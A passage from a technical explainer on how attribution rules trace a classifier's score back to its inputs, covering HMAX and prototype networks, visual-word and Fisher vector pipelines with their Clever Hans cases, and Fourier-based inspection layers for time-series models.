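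The other experiment used photographs of chairs and dalmatians from Caltech101, a standard collection for object recognition. Each category had 60 images, which the researchers split at random into 30 for training and 30 for testing, ten times. They took 1,000 templates from random patches of the training images. The classifier had no bias term and averaged 94% test accuracy, with a standard deviation of 3%. A support vector machine with a bias reached 93%, so leaving the bias out did not reduce accuracy.

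In many heatmaps, the evidence was on the chair or the dalmatian, but in others it was on the background. In one picture of a dalmatian, the surroundings looked much like the dog's spots, so the mistake is easy to understand. In one picture of a chair, there was no obvious reason for the background to count as evidence of a chair. The researchers judged by eye that the network classified 5 of 60 test images correctly but mainly because of the background. They also pasted a dalmatian and a chair into one image. The network classified it as a dalmatian, and the heatmap showed weak support for a chair on the chair's side and stronger support for a dalmatian on the dog.

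The count of 5 is rough because the paper doesn't define a measure of how much evidence lies on the background. A heatmap also can't show whether the network relied on the background or the rules misplaced the credit. Replacing the background and recomputing the score would distinguish between these explanations.

Landecker's thesis tests HMAX on AnimalDB, a set of 1,200 photographs, half of which contain an animal. HMAX had become known among neuroscientists partly because its accuracy on this set was close to that of people who saw each picture very briefly. Landecker's version reached about 78% accuracy, but for some correctly classified animals, the heatmaps showed the largest contributions coming from the background. This led Landecker to look at the photographs again and find that many of the animal pictures had blurred backgrounds, while the others tended to be sharp all over. A network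 could use this difference to tell the classes apart, which gives the heatmaps some outside support. It also weakens HMAX's accuracy as evidence that the model resembles the visual cortex, although it doesn't prove that the network used the blur.

### Signs and blank inputs

Since no share is negative, the classifier's weights determine the sign of every contribution. An input can contribute negatively to the category only if it belongs to a patch that matched a template with a negative weight. Its contribution to the unit it feeds is never negative, even when the input is the reason that unit has a low value.

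In the example, input c differs from its template by 0.78, which is most of the reason z₂ is only 0.50. If c had matched perfectly, z₂ would have been 0.91 and the score 0.69. The mismatch therefore raised the score by 0.41, but c's computed contribution is −0.19.

The −0.19 is defensible because the patch did resemble the template somewhat, compared with no match at all, and c was part of the patch. But whether c raised or lowered z₂ depends on the value used to represent its absence, which could be nearer to the template than the actual value or further from it. The template rule has no baseline, so it can't distinguish these cases and always counts the input as having helped.

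Blank inputs cause a related problem. Suppose a template is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the patch is (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), with β = 5. The last two inputs are blank in both, so they match perfectly and get 34% of the credit each, about two thirds in total. The first input, which contains the edge the template represents, gets only 27% because 0.8 isn't quite 1. The second gets 6% because the template has 0 where the patch has 0.6.

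There is some reason to colour the empty places, since an edge in one of them would have made the match worse. But a reader who sees colour on a blank stretch of wall is likely to conclude that the network found something there.

Neither problem arises if the template layer computes a weighted sum. With the signed shares that Landecker adopted in the thesis, an input that lowers the sum gets a negative share, and an input of zero gets a share of zero. These shares also work for a maximum, which can be written as a sum in which the largest input has coefficient 1 and the others have coefficient 0.

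Landecker proved that in a linear network these shares give the same contributions as multiplying the layers out into a single weighted sum. There is no such proof for networks with maxima, or for radial basis functions, which aren't sums. For those, Landecker kept the 2013 rule and acknowledged that it "formally falls outside of the guarantees".

### Where the detail in a heatmap comes from

The template rule gave clearly different shares to different inputs in the example with a, b and c, but in a network of realistic size it gives nearly the same share to every input.

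An S2 unit has 7 × 7 × 8 = 392 inputs. The patch and the template both have unit length and no negative entries, so the sum of the squared differences between them is at most 2, and the average is at most 2/392, or about 0.005. With β = 5, the exponential is exp(−0.0255) = 0.975 for an input with this squared difference and 1 for a perfect match, so no input can get more than about 2.6% above an equal share.

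An input can fall further below an equal share, but only a few can do so at once. An input's squared difference must exceed 0.139 for its exponential to drop below one half. If the squared differences total 2, at most 14 of the 392 inputs can exceed that threshold. The total is usually much smaller in a winning patch. For example, if the unit's value is 0.37, the squared differences add up to 0.2, so at most one input can exceed it.

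The shares are nearly even because the rule adds the 392 exponentials, while the unit multiplies them. Multiplying 392 factors that average 0.975 gives about 0.00005, so small differences between the inputs determine whether a patch matches. The rule divides each exponential by the sum of all of them, so the same differences barely affect the shares. A larger β would make the shares less even, but β is part of the trained model, and changing it only for the explanation would mean explaining a different network.

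Replacing the S2 shares with 1/392 each would therefore give almost the same heatmap. The heatmap's detail comes mostly from the maxima. At C2, the maximum selects one of 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 patches for each template, which places the evidence in a particular area of 43 × 43 pixels. At C1, the share of each of the 392 inputs goes to the strongest of 50 edge detectors, which assigns the evidence to particular edges inside that area.

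Overlap between neighbouring units also adds some unevenness. Landecker's heatmaps for a similar network, which told a ∨ from a ∧, were blotchy even along the lines of a single shape. Landecker explains that some units have more chances to receive credit because they feed more units above them than their neighbours do. In that network, each C1 unit feeds between four and nine. However, only one S2 patch per template receives any credit to pass down, so overlap between S2 patches can't be the cause. The unevenness must come from lower layers, where one edge detector can supply the maximum for several overlapping C1 units and one pixel feeds several detectors. A bright spot on a line therefore doesn't mean that this part of the line mattered more.

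A later method for a similar type of network uses a much sharper template rule. ProtoPNet is an image classifier that compares patches of a convolutional network's output with stored examples, called prototypes, then takes a weighted sum of the best match for each prototype. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) traces its decisions with prototypical relevance propagation. The method also gives the winning patch all the credit, but then divides this among the patch's 128 channels in proportion to 1/((xᵢ − pᵢ)² + ε), where ε is a small constant.

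For the inputs a and b above, this formula gives shares of 95% and 5% instead of 55% and 45%. But it makes the problem with blanks worse. With ε = 0.0001, a channel that matches exactly gets about 100 times the share of one that is off by 0.10, even if it matches only because both values are zero.

ProtoPNet makes its own heatmaps by enlarging the map of match values to the size of the image, without tracing. In a photograph of a horse with the photographer's watermark in a corner, the enlarged map covered both the text and the grass around it, whereas the traced heatmap picked out the text. Gautam and colleagues trained a network on traffic signs after adding a yellow square to every stop sign. The network recognised all stop signs with the square but only 6.5% of those without it.

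In the enlarged maps, two of the ten stop-sign prototypes appeared to respond to the square. Removing those two cut accuracy on signs with the square to 21.6%, but retraining only the last layer brought it back to 88.8%, so the other eight must also have carried information about the square. In another network, trained with the square on half the stop signs, the traced heatmaps showed the square for all ten prototypes. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) adopted the tracing method for a similar reason, since enlarging a map assumes that the layers below preserve spatial positions.

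These results support tracing through the lower layers. They say little about the sharper template rule, because the enlarged maps leave out both.

### The runner-up in a maximum

The heatmap's detail depends on which patch matches best, even when another matches almost as well. Suppose the best patch for z₁ matches at 0.80 and a patch elsewhere in the image matches at 0.78. The maximum rule assigns the whole 1.60 to the first patch and nothing to the second. But covering the first patch would only lower z₁ to 0.78 and the score from 1.10 to 1.06. Near-ties like this are likely in any picture with repeated patterns, such as a dog with many spots.

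The rule for ties doesn't help, because it applies only when the values are exactly equal. If the second patch's value rose from 0.78 to 0.81, all the credit would move to another part of the image, while the score would change by only 0.02. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a smoother rule that shares credit in proportion to the inputs' values.

The Shapley value is another way to divide a maximum among its inputs, and it is easy to compute exactly in this case. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) uses it to divide credit among the documents behind an AI search engine's answer, and the same calculation works for patches. Each input covers the interval from 0 to its own value, and each part of that interval is divided equally among the inputs that cover it. Both patches cover the interval from 0 to 0.78, so each gets 0.39. The winner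 also gets the remaining 0.02, which only it covers.

| Way of crediting the feature's 0.80 | Winner (0.80) | Runner-up (0.78) |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 0.80 | 0 |
| Shapley value with baseline 0 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Fall in the feature when only this patch is removed | 0.02 | 0 |

The bottom row is a poor attribution because it accounts for only 0.02 of the 0.80. Patel and colleagues make the same objection to removing documents one at a time. When two documents provide the same evidence, neither appears to matter.

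People seem to share credit more as the Shapley value does. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) told 52 people a story about three men who jointly earned a dollar for each correct answer given by the highest scorer among them. The men had 5, 4 and 0 correct answers. The Shapley value divides the $5 into $3, $2 and $0, and the participants' answers agreed with it much better than with the other methods tested. This supports the Shapley value as a way of communicating credit, but it isn't evidence about what a network computes. Winner-takes-all is a defensible account of that computation, because the unit's output is a copy of the winner's value.

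The Shapley value also needs a sensible baseline when there are thousands of inputs. If all 4,096 patches in an image match a template at 0.30 or better, a baseline of 0 spreads 0.30 of the 0.80 evenly over them. If the baseline is 0.30 and all but the top two patches match at exactly that level, the best match gets 0.26, the second-best 0.24 and the rest nothing. The heatmap then shows both places where the pattern occurred, and the contributions add up to the 0.50 by which the feature exceeded its baseline.

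## Tracing contributions through visual words and Fisher vectors

The networks of the previous section keep only the best match for each template. Until neural networks overtook them, many of the best image classifiers instead averaged over thousands of small patches. Tracing a feature's contribution in these classifiers means dividing it among all the patches. Bach and colleagues worked out how to do this in the paper that introduced LRP.

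### From patches to a score

The pipeline starts with local descriptors, lists of numbers that each summarise a small patch of the image. The best-known kind is SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which divides the patch into a 4 × 4 grid. For each cell, it records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions, giving 128 numbers in total. The pipeline usually computes descriptors at regular intervals across the whole image.

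Before training the classifier, the program sorts descriptors from the training images into clusters. The centre of each cluster is a visual word. One word might stand for fur and another for the rim of a wheel. A mapping m_d(l) then states how strongly descriptor l belongs to word d. In the simplest version it is 1 for the nearest word and 0 for the others, while softer versions divide each descriptor among several words. Pooling averages over the image's M descriptors to give one entry per word:

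z_d = (1/M) Σ m_d(l)

The vector z resembles a count of the words in a document. Researchers call it a bag of words because it doesn't record where in the picture each visual word occurred.

The last stage is often a kernel classifier, which scores an image by comparing its vector with the vectors tᵢ of training images:

f(z) = b + Σ aᵢ · k(tᵢ, z)

The kernel k measures how similar two vectors are. A support vector machine sets many of the weights aᵢ to zero, and the rest are positive if training image i belongs to the category and negative if it doesn't. To trace a decision, Bach and colleagues divide the score among the visual words, then each word's contribution among the descriptors, and then each descriptor's contribution among its pixels.

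### Dividing the score among the words

Some kernels are sums with a separate term k_d for each word. The linear kernel has the terms t_d · z_d, and the histogram intersection kernel has the terms min(t_d, z_d), which measure how much the two counts overlap. With such a kernel the classifier is additive, and collecting the terms for each of the V words gives the contributions exactly:

C(z_d) = b/V + Σ aᵢ · k_d(tᵢ_d, z_d)

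The rule spreads the bias evenly over the words.

Two other common kernels don't separate in this way. With c as a constant, the Gaussian kernel and the chi-squared kernel that Bach and colleagues use are

k(t, z) = exp(−c · Σ (t_d − z_d)²)

k(t, z) = exp(−c · Σ (t_d − z_d)² / (t_d + z_d))

The exponential of a sum is a product, so the effect of one word depends on how well all the others match. For these kernels, Bach and colleagues approximate the score with a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the curved function with a flat one that touches it at a chosen point z⁰:

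C(z_d) = (z_d − z⁰_d) · ∂f/∂z_d(z⁰), where f(z⁰) = 0

The point z⁰ is a baseline. Its score must be zero, because otherwise the expansion would contain a constant f(z⁰) that belongs to no word. The contributions then account for what moved the image's score away from zero, where the classifier is undecided. The baseline should also be close to z, because the approximation gets worse with distance.

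One can find such a point by taking an image whose score has the opposite sign and searching the straight line between the two images' vectors. A continuous score must be zero somewhere on that line, and repeatedly halving the interval where the sign changes locates the zero. Each image of opposite sign gives one candidate point. Bach and colleagues suggest keeping the candidate with the smallest approximation error or averaging over several good ones.

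An example with two visual words shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the only training image with a nonzero weight is t = (1, 1), with weight 1. The bias is −0.5, and the kernel is Gaussian with c = 1. An image with the same vector scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The score peaks there, so the gradient at the image itself is zero, and using it would attribute none of the score to either word.

| Opposite image | Zero point on the line | Word 1 | Word 2 | Total |
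|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0.17, 1) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0.17) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| (0, 0) | (0.41, 0.41) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

All three zero points are equally close to the image, but they divide the credit very differently. Averaging the first two rows would restore the symmetry between the words but wouldn't correct the total, which is 39% too high in every row.

*Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025) avoids the approximation by computing exact Shapley values for any kernel that is a product of one factor per feature, which includes both kernels above. The method removes a feature by replacing its factor with 1. Adding feature j to a set of features then multiplies each training image's term by feature j's factor, so the term changes by its old value times (factor − 1). Computing the Shapley value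 requires summing these changes over all sets of the other features. The sums for sets of each size are the coefficients of a polynomial that a program can build one factor at a time, so the computation grows with the square of the number of features instead of exponentially. In the paper's timings, the method handled 1,000 features, while trying every set handled at most 20 in 20 seconds. The earlier *RKHS-SHAP* (2021) accepts kernels that aren't products but estimates the Shapley values.

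The contributions add up to the score minus a constant, which is awkward because removing a feature sets its Gaussian factor to 1, the value for a perfect match. A removed feature therefore counts as matching every training image perfectly at once. In the example with two words, both factors are already 1, so both words get a contribution of zero. With a single positively weighted training image, no feature could get a positive contribution. The contributions are exact, but they measure how far the image falls short of a perfect match, and people asking for the evidence rarely want to know that.

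### From words to descriptors

To divide a word's contribution, Bach and colleagues give each descriptor a share in proportion to what it added to the average:

share(l → z_d) = m_d(l) / Σ m_d(l′), with the sum over all descriptors l′

This example uses two words, A and B, and three descriptors. The first descriptor belongs entirely to A, the second belongs half to each word, and the third belongs entirely to B, so z = (0.5, 0.5). The classifier uses the histogram intersection kernel, a bias of 1 and two training images, (0.7, 0.3) with weight 10 and (0.1, 0.9) with weight −10.

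Word A contributes 10 · 0.5 − 10 · 0.1 = 4 and word B contributes 10 · 0.3 − 10 · 0.5 = −2. Adding half the bias to each gives 4.5 and −1.5, which sum to the score of 3. Descriptor 1 supplied two thirds of word A and descriptor 2 the other third. Descriptor 2 supplied one third of word B and descriptor 3 the other two thirds.

| | Descriptor 1 | Descriptor 2 | Descriptor 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
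| From word A | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| From word B | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Contribution | 3.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |

The formula fails when a word doesn't occur in the image, because the denominator is then zero. Such a word can still affect the score. If all three descriptors belonged to A, word B would have the value 0 but would keep its 0.5 of the bias. With a chi-squared kernel, B's absence would also make the image less similar to every training image that contains B. Bach and colleagues divide a missing word's contribution equally among all descriptors.

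The equal split preserves the total, but it spreads the effect of a missing feature over specific locations, although the effect came from none of them. If the lack of wheels counts against "bus", every patch gets the same small negative amount, including patches where no wheel could be. An even tint across a heatmap may therefore mean that a feature was missing.

Some pipelines pool with a generalised mean instead of a plain average:

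z_d = ((1/M) Σ m_d(l)^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 the pooling takes the average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. Descriptor l's share is m_d(l)^p / Σ m_d(l′)^p, because the pooling sums the p-th powers. For word A, the values 1 and 0.5 give shares of 67% and 33% at p = 1, and 80% and 20% at p = 2. In the limit, the strongest descriptor receives the whole share, as under the maximum rule for HMAX.

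### From descriptors to pixels

Bach and colleagues make no assumption about how a descriptor depends on the individual pixels in its patch, so they divide the descriptor's contribution equally among those pixels. A pixel's total contribution is the sum of its shares from all the patches that cover it.

Suppose the picture in the example is a row of eight pixels, and the three descriptors cover pixels 1–4, 3–6 and 5–8. Descriptor 1 contributes 0.75 to each pixel it covers, descriptor 2 contributes 0.25 and descriptor 3 contributes −0.25. Pixels 1 and 2 then get 0.75 each, pixels 3 and 4 get 1.00 each, pixels 5 and 6 get 0, and pixels 7 and 8 get −0.25 each. The total is still 3. But pixels 3 and 4 are highest only because two patches with positive contributions overlap there, and pixels 5 and 6 are zero only because two contributions cancel.

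On a regular grid, the result is a map of the descriptors' contributions, blurred by the width of a patch. Bach and colleagues saw this when they trained a chi-squared classifier to detect polygons in 102 × 102 pixel tiles of drawn polygons and circles. The training labels gave no positions, but the heatmap was positive around polygons, weakly negative around circles and close to zero elsewhere. The colour extended past the outlines because the larger SIFT patches were 36 pixels wide. The test supports the signs and rough positions that the Taylor approximation produced, but not its exact values.

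They also explained histogram intersection classifiers trained on photographs from the 2009 PASCAL VOC, a yearly competition in recognising everyday objects. Fur counted as evidence for "cat", but so did wood and plaster with a similar texture. Blue sky counted towards "aeroplane", while the planes' tails consistently counted against it. These examples were few and selected, but they raised the question of how much such classifiers relied on the object at all.

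### Fisher vectors

A Fisher vector records more than how often each word occurs. The program fits a Gaussian mixture model to the training descriptors, which describes them as a blend of bell-shaped clusters, each with a weight π, a mean μ and a standard deviation s in every dimension. The vector then measures how the descriptors in one image depart from that blend. If γ(l) is the degree to which descriptor l belongs to a given cluster, the descriptor adds three kinds of entries:

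(γ(l) − π) / √π, for the cluster's weight

γ(l) · (l − μ) / (s√π), for the mean, once per dimension

γ(l) · ((l − μ)²/s² − 1) / √(2π), for the spread, once per dimension

In the last formula, π is the cluster's weight, not the circle constant. With a linear classifier on top, the division among entries is exact.

Unlike word counts, Fisher vector entries can be negative. A descriptor above the cluster's mean adds a positive amount, one below it adds a negative amount, and the two can nearly cancel. Bach and colleagues had said their rule covered Fisher vectors, because the contributions add up correctly even with negative terms. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016) found that a correct total wasn't enough and that the original rule had "tacitly assumed" mostly non-negative values.

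Suppose two descriptors add 5 and −4.9 to an entry, which makes it 0.1, and the entry contributes 1 to the score. Proportional shares give the descriptors 50 and −49. An entry that has little effect on the score would then dominate the heatmap, and a tiny change in either descriptor could reverse the colours. The 2016 paper therefore adds a constant ε to the magnitude of the denominator. LRP also uses this stabilised rule for neural networks. The table compares this rule with proportional shares and with the absolute-value rule from an earlier section.

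| Rule | Descriptor adding 5 | Descriptor adding −4.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 50 | −49 | 1 |
| Stabilised, ε = 1 | 4.55 | −4.45 | 0.09 |
| Stabilised, ε = 100 | 0.050 | −0.049 | 0.001 |
| Absolute values | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1 |

Taking absolute values conserves the total but hides the opposition between the two descriptors. The stabilised rule preserves this opposition but does not conserve the total, because it passes on only the fraction |z|/(|z| + ε) of each entry's contribution, where |z| is the size of the descriptors' sum for that entry. With ε = 100, that is 0.1% for the entry above but 83% for an entry whose descriptors add up to 500. The rule in effect reduces the contribution of entries in which the descriptors disagree, so the heatmap represents the part of the score that rests on consistent evidence. Heatmaps are usually divided by their largest value for display,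 which hides how much of the score is missing.

### Two classifiers on the same photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues used the new rule to compare a Fisher vector classifier with a neural network on PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 9,963 photographs and 20 categories. The figures below are average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks photographs that contain the object above those that don't.

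| Category | Fisher vectors | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Mean of all 20 | 59.99% | 72.12% |

The published paper gives the Fisher vectors' mean as 55.99%, a misprint, since the 20 individual figures average 59.99%. Both systems are now of historical interest. The network was trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, before PASCAL VOC, so the comparison reflects differences in training data as well as design.

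Before interpreting the heatmaps, the researchers checked that they reflected the Fisher vector classifier's behaviour. They replaced an image's descriptors with random ones drawn from the Gaussian mixture, starting where the contributions were highest. The classifier's score, averaged over a number of random replacements, fell faster than when they replaced descriptors in random order. This is an easy test to pass, since any informative ordering should beat a random one. Because the test altered descriptors rather than pixels, it also couldn't show whether it was reasonable to spread contributions evenly within each patch.

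On pictures of sheep, the Fisher vector classifier relied on the texture of the wool and on the grass, and a human face counted against "sheep". The network relied more on the animal's outline. On pictures of boats, the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on the water in the lower part of the picture, while the network relied on the boat.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) continued the analysis and found that boats below the horizon often counted against "boat" in the Fisher vector heatmaps, presumably because they covered some of the water. In a test on a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the image counted strongly against "boat" in the Fisher vector classifier, which predicted an aeroplane. In the network, the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for a boat. The Fisher vector classifier's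 failure is what one would expect from the heatmaps, though a single picture is weak evidence.

To measure the use of background across whole categories, both papers compute an outside-to-inside ratio. PASCAL VOC supplies a rectangle around each object, so one can compare the average contributions in the two areas:

ratio = (mean positive contribution per pixel outside the rectangle) / (mean positive contribution per pixel inside it)

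A ratio of 1 means the background is as densely covered with evidence as the object. The Fisher vector classifier had higher ratios than the network in most categories, especially "boat" and "aeroplane". The network's ratios were relatively high for chairs, sofas and dining tables, which often appear together, so evidence for one can lie on another.

The ratio is a rough measure. A rectangle around a slanted aeroplane contains a lot of sky, and that sky counts as inside. Spreading each patch's contribution evenly over its pixels also raises the Fisher vector ratios, because the SIFT patches were roughly 16 to 40 pixels wide and a patch on the edge of an object passes part of its contribution to pixels outside the rectangle. The researchers used a different redistribution rule for the network, which gives much finer heatmaps. Some of the difference in ratios must come from the redistribution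 methods, especially for small objects, but a blur of 40 pixels is too small to move the evidence for a boat to the bottom of a picture 480 pixels across.

### The horse classifier and the source tag

The two classifiers had almost the same average precision at recognising horses, but *Analyzing Classifiers* reports that their heatmaps had almost nothing in common. The network's evidence lay on the horse and rider. For one picture, nearly all the Fisher vector classifier's evidence was in the bottom left corner, far from the horse.

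The corner contained a source tag, a small line of text naming the website the photograph came from. The researchers found similar tags in about a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, all from one online collection of horse photographs. Others had used the dataset as a standard test for years without noticing. The test pictures had the same tags, so test accuracy couldn't reveal the problem, as in the earlier example of faces photographed indoors.

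To check that the Fisher vector classifier depended on the tag, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph that the classifier had recognised, the classifier no longer detected a horse. The evidence in the corner disappeared from the heatmap, and the rest stayed the same. Removing the tag barely changed the network's output. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a meadow, where the classifier had correctly detected no horse, the classifier detected one.

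These edits show that the tag could decide the outcome in particular pictures. To find out how common this was, the researchers developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups heatmaps by similarity. It shrinks each heatmap to 20 × 20 values, links each one to those most like it, and looks for clusters with few links between them. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, this gave four groups:

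- evidence on a horse and rider
- evidence on a source tag in an upright picture
- evidence on hurdles and other parts of a riding competition
- evidence on a source tag in a wide picture

Neither the photographs themselves nor the network's heatmaps fell into these groups, so the pattern came from the Fisher vector classifier and not just from the pictures. The classifier also found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones, while the network found about the same share in both. Pictures from a specialist website may show horses more clearly, which could explain the classifier's result, but clearer pictures should have helped the network too.

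Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned the tag partly because the training set was small and partly because the classifier used a spatial pyramid. The pyramid computes a separate Fisher vector for each of eight areas: the whole image, three strips and four quarters. This restores some of the positional information that pooling discards and usually improves accuracy, but it also lets the classifier weight whatever appears in the bottom left quarter separately. The tag was also easier to learn than a horse because it always looked much the same and was always in the same place.

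The network also had a flaw, which the researchers missed when they looked through its heatmaps for all 20 categories. SpRAy grouped together aeroplane pictures whose evidence lay along the top and bottom borders. The network required square images, so the researchers had extended each photograph by repeating its edge pixels, which produced bands of plain blue for planes in flight. The aeroplane score fell sharply when they padded the same pictures with random noise instead, and it rose when they added sky-blue bands to pictures without a plane.

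## Tracing contributions through Fourier transforms and other signal features

A heatmap over a photograph works because people can see what a highlighted patch contains. Recordings of sound, heartbeats and machine vibrations are harder to read because each sample is a single measurement, such as the air pressure at one instant. A tone is a pattern that repeats over many samples, so people can rarely tell from a list of important samples which tone mattered. Users may therefore want to see which frequencies mattered when a classifier takes raw samples, or which moments of the recording mattered when it takes frequencies.

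### The inverse transform as an extra layer

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites N samples as a sum of N waves. Wave k completes k cycles over the recording, and its entry in the transform is a complex number:

yₖ = (1/√N) Σ xₙ · exp(−2πi · kn/N)

Samples and waves are numbered from 0. The size of the entry, rₖ, is the wave's strength. Its angle, φₖ, is the phase, which determines where in its cycle the wave starts. Entry 0 is proportional to the signal's mean. When the samples are ordinary real numbers, entries k and N − k mirror each other and together describe one tone. The inverse transform adds the waves up again and recovers every sample exactly:

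xₙ = (1/√N) Σ rₖ · cos(2πkn/N + φₖ)

*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) explains a network trained on time samples in terms of frequencies. The method places a Fourier transform and its inverse in front of the network. The two cancel, so the output stays the same and the network needs no retraining. The inverse transform acts as the network's first layer, and its inputs are frequencies.

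This layer only computes weighted sums, so the ordinary rule of sharing in proportion to the terms applies. Wave k supplies the term rₖ · cos(2πkn/N + φₖ)/√N of sample n. Dividing this by xₙ gives the wave's share, and adding up over the samples gives its contribution:

C(yₖ) = (rₖ/√N) Σ cos(2πkn/N + φₖ) · C(xₙ)/xₙ

The inverse transform requires the form above, although the published formula has a minus sign before the phase and omits 1/√N. The total is conserved because the waves' terms in each sample add up to xₙ. Under most LRP rules, C(xₙ) is xₙ times a finite factor, so a program can use that factor directly instead of dividing by xₙ, which may be zero.

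When a model takes the complex spectrum as input, the forward Fourier transform is the extra layer, and the same rule passes contributions from frequencies back to samples.

### One signal in two representations

The four samples (1, 0, −1, 0) form one cycle of a wave, and their transform is (0, 1, 0, 1). The two nonzero entries are mirror images that describe this one tone. If the score is the first sample, x₀ = 1, that sample gets all the credit in the time domain, while in the frequency domain the formula gives each of the two nonzero entries (1/2) · cos(0) · 1 = ½.

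Both attributions are correct because they divide the same score over different sets of inputs. The score is x₀, which is also half the sum of the four frequency entries. Either setting the first sample to zero or removing the tone would reduce the score to 0. Adding the two attributions would count the score twice, since each accounts for all of it.

A second score for the same signal, (x₀ − x₂)/2, shows what the frequency attribution leaves out:

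| Score | Contributions of the samples | Contributions of the frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, ½, 0, ½) |
| (x₀ − x₂)/2 | (½, 0, ½, 0) | (0, ½, 0, ½) |

The first classifier uses a single instant of the signal, while the second compares two instants half a cycle apart. The signal contains only one tone, so that tone gets all the credit in both cases. Assigning credit to a frequency therefore doesn't prove that a classifier measures that frequency.

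### Overlapping windows

The Fourier transform of a whole recording doesn't directly show when a tone occurred. The short-time Fourier transform multiplies the signal by a window, which is zero outside a short stretch, and transforms the result. It then moves the window along and repeats. A spectrogram plots the strength of each frequency over time.

Windows often overlap, so one sample can affect several of them. To recover sample n, one adds the inverse transforms of all the windows and divides by Wₙ, the sum of their weights at that sample. The contribution formula needs the same division by Wₙ. If two windows cover a sample with weights 0.75 and 0.25, they get 75% and 25% of the sample's contribution, and each share is then divided among that window's frequencies.

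The total is conserved as long as the windows leave no sample with Wₙ = 0, but the total for one window matches the summed contributions of its samples only if the windows don't overlap. For windows that don't overlap, Vielhaben and colleagues recommend sharp edges, because a smooth window would give almost no weight to the samples at its ends. But sharp edges make a pure tone leak into other frequencies. Shorter windows locate a sound better in time but worse in frequency.

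*CENDRe* (2026) extends inspection layers to the discrete wavelet transform, which uses short waves of different lengths and has an exact inverse. It leaves out the continuous wavelet transform, which has no exact inverse.

### What inspection layers found

Vielhaben and colleagues first tested the method on artificial signals, each a sum of sine waves with 2,560 samples. The network had to recognise which of four particular frequencies were present, and did so with 99.9% accuracy. The contributions were spread almost evenly over time, but when they were expressed by frequency, 94% of the positive contributions fell on the four informative frequencies, compared with 51% for plain sensitivity. That share was 80% for a network trained and tested with much more noise. It was only 36% with windows a tenth of the signal long, even without the extra noise, because such short windows blur neighbouring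 frequencies.

They then trained two networks to tell male from female voices in recordings of spoken digits. One took the waveform as input and was 92% accurate, and the other took the strength of each frequency and was 98% accurate. For male voices, the waveform network relied on the fundamental frequency, at 99–156 Hz, and the next two harmonics, while the frequency network relied mostly on the fundamental. For female voices, the frequency network also used frequencies of 18–20 Hz, which are noise. The average correlation between the two networks' frequency attributions was only 0.43.

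In another experiment, the researchers added noise to every spoken zero in the training data. The resulting network labelled 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the digit. In the time domain, the only visible sign of this was some contribution from the silence before and after the word. In the frequency domain, the contributions were concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was. This is good evidence for the method because the researchers knew what the network had learned.

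The evidence is weaker for a network that sorted heartbeats into five types with 95.3% accuracy. In the time domain, the contributions seemed to fall on the sharp spike that cardiologists examine. In the frequency domain, the largest contribution was at frequency 0, which represents the signal's mean, for 44.3% of the test beats. The researchers concluded that the network relied on the mean instead of medically meaningful features. But a spike also raises the mean, and in a signal that never falls below zero, no entry of the transform is larger than the one at frequency 0. Some of the contribution at frequency 0 may therefore come from the spike. Running the network on beats with the mean removed would help determine whether it relies on the mean.

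### Cross-domain integrated gradients

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, apply integrated gradients to the transformed signal. They choose an invertible, differentiable transform T and let z = T(x) and g(z) = f(T⁻¹(z)), so g computes the network's score from the transformed signal. They compute the integrated gradients of g along the straight line from the baseline's transform to z. For complex entries, they treat the real and imaginary parts as two inputs and add their contributions, which keeps the result complete.

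They also show that for the Fourier transform, this is equivalent to computing integrated gradients in time and passing the result through an inspection layer. Their final formula contains an extra factor of 2, which would double the total, but the argument holds without it. The two methods are equivalent because the transform is linear, so a straight line between two spectra is also a straight line between the two signals, and both methods average the same gradients. For a nonlinear transform, such as one that takes logarithms, the straight line becomes a curve in time, and the equivalence fails.

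In a faithfulness test on spoken digits, where lower is better, the new method scored 0.19 in the frequency domain, and integrated gradients with an inspection layer scored 0.252. Equivalent methods should score the same, but the 0.252 came from an earlier study, so differences in set-up probably explain the gap. *FreqRISE* (2024), which hides random sets of frequencies to see how the output changes and needs no gradients, scored 0.160.

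Kechris and colleagues also explained a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. The contributions to an accurate estimate came from the heart's frequency and its second harmonic, while those to an estimate that was wrong by 27 beats per minute came from interference, such as the wearer's movements. Deleting the 3% of frequencies with the highest contributions changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 9 for random frequencies.

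Some signals are better suited to other transforms. For example, each scalp electrode picks up a mixture of sources, including muscles, and independent component analysis can separate these sources. In a seizure detector, removing the highest-ranked component changed the predicted seizure probability by 0.178, compared with 0.008 for a random component. The researchers warn that a badly chosen transform can produce a clean-looking but misleading map.

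### Envelope spectra and faulty bearings

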